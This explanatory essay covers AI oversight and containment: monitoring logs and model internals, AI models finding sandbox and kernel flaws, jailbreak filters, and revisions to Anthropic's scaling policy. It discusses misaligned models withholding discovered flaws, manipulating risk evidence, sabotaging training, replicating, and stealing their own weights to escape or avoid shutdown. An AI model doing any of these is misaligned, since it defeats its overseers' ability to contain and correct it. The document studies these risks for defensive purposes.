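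Whether that is enough depends on g(c), the capability a guard needs against a system of capability c. If g(c) also grows as the square root of c, oversight keeps pace. If a guard has to be as capable as the system, it falls further behind every year, even though the company never cuts its share of the effort. The paper cautions that S/A is only assumed to measure adequate oversight, and it recommends measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder as well as how much money it receives.

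### Logging everything and having AI read it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI check them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (employees and AI systems), and training that departs from the constitution, a public document describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic listed this version as current in December 2026.

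Logs have an advantage over live monitoring because a company can reread them when it has a better monitor. That monitor only has to match the older system that produced the logs. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in by rereading old transcripts, but only seven months later. Rereading does little about harm that nobody can undo, and it works only if the agents could not alter the logs.

The policy also covers the regress. It says that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind a company's risk assessments, while also being skilled at deception. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful thought about whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may well catch mistakes that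 staff overlooked, but its approval can't add much confidence that it is safe, because a misaligned Claude would also have strong reason to approve.

Outside observers are another check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing measurements of how well it oversees its agents. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several other organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. These evaluators will also need help reading the logs, but they have less to lose from an unwelcome finding.

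Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this text is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic has turned towards white-box monitoring, which examines a model's internal activity directly.

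Examining a model's internal activity could allow an overseer to monitor a system more capable than itself. A tool that detected deception inside a model might not have to be cleverer than the model, just as a doctor reading a brain scan does not have to be cleverer than the patient. Researchers have made progress in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

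### The control paradox

Each monitor, filter and translation tool adds to what overseers have to understand. Liu and Xu describe a "control paradox" in which using more technology to strengthen control over AI makes the whole system more complex, which can leave people with less control. Since nobody can fully explain a deep learning model's decisions, people add tools to interpret and monitor it, and those tools may become "black boxes" themselves. A supervisor who sees an alarm then has to work out whether the agent did something wrong or the monitor made an error.

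The number of possible interactions between parts of a monitoring setup grows faster than the number of parts. An agent and one monitor form a single pair. Adding a second monitor, a filter and a program that collects the logs makes five parts and ten pairs, and a change to any part may disrupt the others. A new version of the agent might format its output differently, causing the filter to discard what the monitor needs. Added parts also give attackers more targets. A central store of logs from all of a company's AI development would be very valuable to a thief.

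Liu and Xu argue for the paradox in general terms and do not measure it. It surely doesn't hold for every safeguard, because some make a system easier to understand. For example, a rule that blocks all outgoing traffic adds one part to the system, but overseers no longer have to work out what the agent might send. The paradox applies best to safeguards that are complicated and whose verdicts people can't check.

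*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, recommends increasing what overseers can handle and reducing the variety in what agents do. It claims, based on Ashby's law of requisite variety, that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". That is too strong, because overseers need to distinguish only the behaviours that call for different responses. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) also applies Ashby's law to the oversight of agents but says that this is not a proof. Still, the advice to reduce variety is sound. If an agent can only look up an order, issue a refund of up to $50 or pass the customer to a person, its monitor has only three kinds of action to check.

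## Building defences with the capability being restricted

Some defences are hard to build without the capability they are meant to restrict. To repair a sandbox, somebody has to find its flaws, and an AI model that can find them may also be able to escape through them. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons has to recognise such help, so its developers need examples of it. Both defences are still possible, but building them raises the problem of who should have the capability and whether they can give it up afterwards.

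### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

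One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. In the example most relevant to containment, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system to get from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control of the machine. Many sandboxes rely on the kernel to keep programs apart, so an agent inside one may start from a position similar to the ordinary user's. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

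Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important programs before similar models became common. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

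Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, found the sceptics partly right. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

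The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the tools the project already used.

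This difference counts against the matching claim, the idea that a guard must be as capable as the system it guards. If older models can find most of the flaws, defenders can do much of the repair work with a model weaker than the best attacking model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Skill at exploitation also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms than earlier models. But withholding Mythos Preview probably hindered attackers more than defenders.

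A developer can also have such a model search for flaws in the sandbox that will later contain it. Engineers can confirm any flaw it reports by running the exploit, but they can't tell whether it left one out, and a misaligned model might withhold a flaw for its own use. The developer could have several other models search the same code, including older ones it has more reason to trust. This brings back the regress of guards in a milder form, since a dishonest model can do harm only by withholding a flaw that every other model also misses.

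### From a known flaw to an installed fix

Finding flaws faster helps only if people can repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or about 14%. The low figure partly reflects timing, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw is made public. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

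PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, shows how long a single repair can take. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one of two critical flaws to a 2024 security audit. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work kept stalling.

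AI made the flaws more urgent to fix. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws with proof of how serious they were. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), Calif had been working through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted hacking models. Developers proposed a fix on September 25, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). The fix eventually changed 390 files because so much of PHP's code relied on the old behaviour. PHP released it on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report.

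The plan was to keep the flaws secret until the fix was released, while large web hosts prepared. On October 20 rumours spread online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. PHP brought the release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation also accused a software distributor, Chainguard, of shipping the fix early. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the fixed program with the old one, so an early copy exposes everybody who is still waiting for the fix.

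Some attackers tried to exploit the flaws before the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the release. These attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the feared wave of mass break-ins had not come, and credited both the coordinated secrecy and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Still, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and attacks on targets in four countries.

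The risk after a fix is released depends on how quickly owners install it and how quickly attackers build an exploit. Suppose a million servers have a flaw, and each week owners fix half of those still vulnerable. An attacker who needs four weeks to build an exploit then finds 62,500 vulnerable servers. An attacker whose AI does the work in a day finds about 906,000, more than 14 times as many.

Now suppose half the owners never install the fix, which is roughly what the security group Cisco Talos estimated for PHP. The slow attacker finds about 531,000 vulnerable servers and the fast one about 953,000. The attacker's AI makes less difference here because so many servers stay unpatched. PHP's developers fixed only version 8.2 and later, so even a perfect flaw-finding model would have done little for owners of older systems, who needed to upgrade or take their servers offline.

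### Filters trained on what they block

Limiting who may use a model works only while few organisations have one like it. To sell such a model widely, a developer needs filters that stop customers from misusing it. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

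Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, show how developers build such filters. They mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each classifier sorts text into "allow" and "block". Its "constitution", which is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave, is a list of rules in ordinary language for what belongs in each category. The rules might allow help with university chemistry homework but forbid help with making a nerve agent.

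A language model uses these rules to write many imaginary requests and answers, some harmless and some forbidden. It also produces versions in other languages and writing styles, so that the classifier learns the subject instead of just memorising phrases. Developers then train the classifier to separate the two groups. If they discover a new threat, they can change the rules and generate more examples.

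To train a classifier on model-written examples of forbidden answers, developers need a model that will write them instead of refusing. They also need to protect the examples, because some may contain dangerous information. But the classifier can probably learn from weapon recipes that wouldn't work, since a recipe with a critical mistake is still recognisable as a weapon recipe. Recognising the subject therefore takes less expertise than making the weapon, although even specialists can find it hard to draw the boundary between vaccine research and weapons research.

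Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and made the model noticeably more expensive to run. The new version wrongly refuses about 0.05% of requests and adds about 1% to the computing cost. On ten million harmless requests a day, the new version would wrongly refuse about 5,000, while the original would add 38,000 refusals.

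*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. This is good evidence that the system can withstand attackers of similar skill with similar amounts of time, but it can't establish how the filter would do against a much more capable AI attacker. Anthropic says that no system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

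Most of the reduction in compute comes from checking in two stages. A linear probe, which takes little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which assesses the request and the answer together. The probe takes numbers from inside the model while the model is working, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. It passes on the exchange if the total is high enough.

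The probe contains almost no knowledge of biology. It relies on the main model's representation of what the conversation is about, so the guard depends on the understanding of the system it guards. In this arrangement g(c), the capability a guard needs against a system of capability c, could stay very low as c rises, because a better model may represent the subject more clearly. This reasoning is safest when the threat is a malicious user, because a misaligned model might not represent its own plans in a form that a probe trained on weapons questions would detect.

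Hacking requests are harder to filter than weapons requests because a request to find flaws in a program may read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Even a filter that analysed the code perfectly could not always tell them apart, so Anthropic also checks who the user is. Since October 6, 2026, its Cyber Verification Program has offered security professionals three levels of access, with reduced filtering for those who qualify. Checking that an applicant works for a real security company requires no hacking skill, but it won't stop a dishonest employee or someone who steals the account.

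### When defenders gain more than attackers

A head start helps defenders only if it lasts longer than the repairs take. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program", meaning that some organisations get the capability before others. A head start of six to 12 months is enough for a repair like PHP's, which took 71 days once the developers made it a priority. It would not have been long enough to cover the indecision before that, or to protect servers whose owners never update them.

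Early access also favours recipients with the staff to act on it. A large company can put engineers on the results straight away, while a small open-source project may receive a hundred reports and have nobody free to read them. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation's bug reports have been rising while its number of contributors has stayed about the same. If Anthropic gives a project like this a better tool for finding flaws without also paying for repairs, the main effect may be a longer list of known, unfixed flaws that somebody could steal.

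Defenders also gain more if the number of flaws is small, because each repair then removes a substantial share of an attacker's options. If the supply is practically endless, repairing a hundred flaws hardly matters. Defenders can estimate the number of flaws with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another independently finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 100. If only one flaw were on both lists, the estimate would be 40 × 50 / 1 = 2,000.

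OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two flaws in PHP that Calif did. This suggests that good searchers find the same serious flaws, so fixing them removes what attackers would have found. It also means that a flaw may not stay secret for long. However, similar AI models tend to find similar flaws and miss similar ones, which increases the overlap between their findings and makes estimates of the total number of flaws based on that overlap too low.

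Evidence from other programs is mixed. Curl's result suggests that years of auditing can leave little for a new model to find. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Either the newer model could find flaws that the older one couldn't, or Mozilla searched harder. If each generation of models can find flaws that the previous one couldn't, defenders have to repeat the work each time, and they need access to the new generation before attackers get it.

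### Needing the capability once or continuously

People may need a dangerous capability to build a defence but not to keep it working. Once engineers have fixed a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the Linux kernel, the fix keeps working even if Anthropic deletes the model. Similarly, a model that writes examples of forbidden content to train a classifier can be switched off after the training. The classifier has to keep running, but it can only allow or block content, so it is much less dangerous than the model.

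Other defences need the capability for as long as they operate. Some Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check new code before releasing it, and models like it can also detect attacks and respond to them automatically. A company that depends on these uses can't stop using the model without losing the protection.

Software needs continuous repair because new code brings new flaws. Suppose a company adds ten flaws a month to its software and fixes 20% of those present each month. The total settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is ten. If a better model doubles the repair rate to 40%, the total settles at 25. If the company stops using any model and makes no more repairs, the total grows by ten a month without limit.

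The dangerous system stays in use only if defenders need it continuously, and that need tends to spread to more of them. Glasswing began with about 50 partners and grew to about 200 within two months. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced hacking tools available. With that many users, restricting access mostly delays attackers, because it can't keep the capability scarce for long. Anthropic then has to rely more on filters, identity checks and the honesty of the users it approves.

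Defenders can sometimes use a restricted model for a one-time job instead of relying on it continuously. Anthropic suggests using models like Mythos Preview to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent many of the mistakes that let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory. A finished rewrite removes most flaws of this kind, including ones nobody has found, and the language keeps preventing them in new code even if nobody runs the model anymore. The language doesn't prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check a password, so somebody still has to look for those.

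## How one framework's containment requirements were merged and rewritten

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was an early frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outran its containment measures. It has since revised the policy eight times, and the newest version it listed in early December 2026 was 3.4, from July. That version has no separate category of containment measures and no unconditional promise to pause. The revisions are evidence about the containment paradox because they show which parts of containment a well-funded developer thought it could manage alone.

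### Containment as a condition for training

In version 1.0, Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model, which it called deployment risks, from the risks of merely possessing one, which it called containment risks. Containment risks included the risk that somebody would steal a model that could help them make weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model would escape by itself while staff were using it. Deployment measures determined when Anthropic could release a model, and containment measures determined when it could train one.

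Anthropic paired the two kinds of measure at each AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Catastrophic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic committed to three containment measures:

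- Its security would make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and other non-state attackers, and expensive for states.
- Only staff who needed to know the training techniques would have access to them.
- It would define ASL-4 and design tests for early signs that a model was approaching it.

None of these was a barrier against the model itself. Anthropic explained that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to survive on its own in the outside world, or to get past even simple security measures to steal its own weights. The rule closest to containing the model was a deployment measure, under which Anthropic would log all internal use of ASL-3 models and monitor the logs for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world.

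The policy also included a way to stop training before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute, the amount of computation used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set a warning threshold low enough that effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, so it could still grow by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 while staff finished testing. If a model overshot anyway, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

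This was a serious answer to the claim that a dangerous capability must exist before anyone can learn to contain it. But it worked only if capability grew smoothly and Anthropic could measure the sixfold margin. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, because nobody had a technique to predict it with confidence.

The self-replication tests were also risky themselves. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. In one task, the model had to build a working imitation of Anthropic's own service at a misspelt web address and collect the access keys of customers who mistyped the real one. In another, it had to write a worm that spread a language-model agent to poorly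 protected machines on a test network. Anthropic planned to give the model a command line connected to the internet throughout these tests, which were meant to determine whether it needed stronger containment.

Anthropic's early thoughts on ASL-4 dealt with escape much more directly. Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model might be able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Under the proposed safeguards, stealing such a model should be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. Automated systems would look for attempts to copy out the weights or alter training runs, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. Testers would confirm that the model could not do harm faster than the alarm could respond.

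The sketch also included "model-augmented security", so Anthropic already expected to need AI to guard AI. It thought sufficient security would probably take new research and several years of planning, but described all of this as a guess that would change.

### Whether escape dropped out of view

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the containment measures with a Security Standard, which it defined as protecting models from unauthorised access, theft or compromise "by malicious actors". An obvious criticism is that this definition covers theft but not escape.

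Much of the text supports the criticism. Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It also listed those outside the standard's scope, such as state programmes that specifically target the company. Neither list includes the model itself. Anthropic removed the rule about monitoring logs for unexpected actions by AI systems and the sketch of ASL-4. Early signs of self-replication no longer triggered ASL-3. They became a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

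Still, the change removed less protection than the wording suggests. The ASL-3 containment measures in version 1.0 were already aimed at human thieves, and many defences against thieves also work against a model. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included requiring a colleague's approval for access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and planting fake weights as traps. A rule that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval also stops a model, as long as the model can't impersonate that person.

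Anthropic also named AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals as a future risk the policy would have to address. It added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, and expected to require a strong case that such models would not pursue misaligned goals.

The main loss was in planning for stronger models. Version 1.0 roughly described security that would hold even if the model helped the thieves. Version 2.0 left ASL-4 undefined, so readers could no longer tell whether Anthropic would have to provide such security.

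Version 2.0 also loosened the timing. Version 1.0 required the containment measures to be ready before a model crossed the threshold. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic found that a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, it could use an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. It would delete the weights only if no interim measure was adequate. Anthropic kept a narrower version of its promise to pause, under which it would not train an equally or more capable model until the full standard was in place.

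### Which insiders count

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. At this level, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Here Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model's weights from theft by states.

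Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training a factor of 3. These multiply to about 35 a year, so two years of progress in one would be a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000.

The same version dropped the commitment to define each safety level's tests before reaching the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

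Version 2.2, from May 2025, changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 Security Standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that, by its later account, it first activated ASL-3 safeguards.

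For the weapons threshold, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, but this argument is weakened by the fact that a single employee could give everyone an unguarded copy by posting the weights online. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic reasoned that the main threat was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

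The second reason is in some ways a return to the concerns of version 1.0, since it treats the model as a possible adversary. But it also creates a gap, because an AI agent that helps run Anthropic's training systems may have much the same access as a sophisticated insider, and the Security Standard had just stopped covering that kind of access. If the agent tried to copy its own weights, only the written case on misalignment would deal with this, and Anthropic did not have to produce one until a model reached AI R&D-4.

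By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had done so. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but still published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

### One table for thieves, employees and AI

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 has a table of four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new kinds. The third, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could secretly make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained. The fourth covers automated research.

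For each threshold, Anthropic separated what it planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. The recommendations for automated research combine jobs that earlier versions had separated or excluded. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that:

- even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to steal the weights or misuse the model;
- malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, cannot use it to cause a catastrophe;
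- the AI systems themselves do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Grouping these threats makes sense because the same control can often stop all three. If two people must review every change to the training code, it matters much less whether a change came from a spy, an angry employee or a misaligned model. The August 2026 risk report follows the same logic in its chapter on misalignment, where Anthropic describes its weight security and its sandboxing during training and evaluations. The company's risk assessments therefore cover escape again, though the policy's table never mentions a model copying its own weights.

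The recommendations also address the insiders that version 2.2 excluded, and Anthropic's own plans do so to a lesser extent. The company will have AI check its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI, but it doesn't guarantee that a malicious employee could not cause a catastrophe. Its other plans for automated research include ambitious security projects, tests of its models' alignment, and published risk reports, but no promise to reach a particular level of security. The recommended level is roughly SL4, the second highest on the research organisation RAND's scale. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends about the same level for the industry but promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

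The table has no row for hacking, which version 2.0 had listed as a capability to investigate. The omission is odd for a containment policy, because hacking is the skill that most directly threatens a sandbox.

Anthropic also stopped using safety levels to set future requirements because it found lists of specific controls too rigid. A developer must now make "a strong argument" for safety. This allows for better methods, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether an argument is strong than to check whether a company has installed a particular control. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument.

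The later revisions were smaller. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the definition of new chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, the row on sabotage had become "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

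Version 3.4 also tightened the definition of automated research. Anthropic now considers the threshold met only if progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI only brings it back to the old rate, the threshold is not met. AI has doubled the speed of progress in that case, but the overall trend has not accelerated.

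| Requirement in version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from thieves | Merged into the Security Standard | Kept at about ASL-3; protection from states moved to industry recommendations |
| Guard against malicious employees | Kept for most employees in 2.0; weakened in 2.2 | Partly kept: Anthropic plans to monitor insiders; the stricter standard is an industry recommendation |
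| Treat early self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards | Weakened to a checkpoint | Dropped as a separate test; misaligned AI has its own row |
| Pause training if safeguards are not ready | Kept, with interim measures allowed | Weakened: depends on what competitors do |
| Define the next safety level in advance | Dropped in 2.1 | Dropped; safety levels describe only current safeguards |
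| Test at fixed intervals with a sixfold margin | Weakened: longer intervals, no fixed margin | Replaced by risk reports every three to six months |
| Lock down or delete the weights of a model that overshoots | Kept as a last resort | Dropped |
| Outside audits (suggested for ASL-4) | Yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Strengthened: outside review of some risk reports |

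Some requirements became public goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early. Unlike missing a containment requirement in 2023, missing a roadmap goal would not have stopped Anthropic from training its next model.

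### The argument for giving up a unilateral pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what all developers do, and Anthropic concluded that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

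Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its tests could often show that a model was near a threshold, but not whether the model had crossed it. In biology, a laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND's report describes SL5, security that would stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

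The argument about competitors predates 2026. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. A footnote in version 2.0 let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Those exceptions depended on something a competitor did, but in version 3.0 Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment even though it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It will still delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

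Critics can reply that if every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause, and each can cite the others as the reason. A promise that requires sacrifice may also persuade competitors and governments that a danger is real. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. A personal post defending the update, *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), argues that the policy never really bound Anthropic because the company could always revise it.

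Whether a lone pause helps depends on how much it changes what other developers do. Suppose three companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 11.5%. If one pauses to improve its safeguards and cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 8.8%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the others above about 5.5%, for example because they have lost a careful competitor to imitate. That could happen, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. The company would also probably lose much less influence from a short pause than from a long one.

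OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and their revisions show some of the same pressures. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked model autonomy as one of its main risks, but the April 2025 revision moved autonomous replication to a lower tier of research topics, much as Anthropic had reduced it to a checkpoint. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on condition that it said so publicly and remained more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework that the value of its safeguards depended on other developers adopting similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, however, it expanded its coverage of loss of control in September 2025, extending the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with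 their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

### A threshold and a delay in November 2026

The situation that the old policy had treated as most dangerous soon arose under the new one. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic amended its stock market prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

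Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security before training a model at the comparable threshold, AI R&D-5. Version 3.4 has no such requirement. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public risk report. The policy requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. With several companies releasing models of similar strength, Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead.

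Anthropic nonetheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had put it off by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

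In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies are still training their models.

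The estimate supports Anthropic's claim that one company can do little to slow the whole field. But in version 1.0, a pause was also meant to give the company time to finish its containment measures before it had the model. Six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic used them to fix weaknesses that the next model would otherwise exploit. That may not be long enough, since AISI needed about two months to make its test environment secure enough to resume most of its evaluations.

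### When good safeguards permit more dangerous systems

Every version of the policy assumes that better safeguards make it more acceptable to build a more capable model. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that this can make safety measures harmful. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. AI systems will eventually fail, whatever people do.
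2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it does.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

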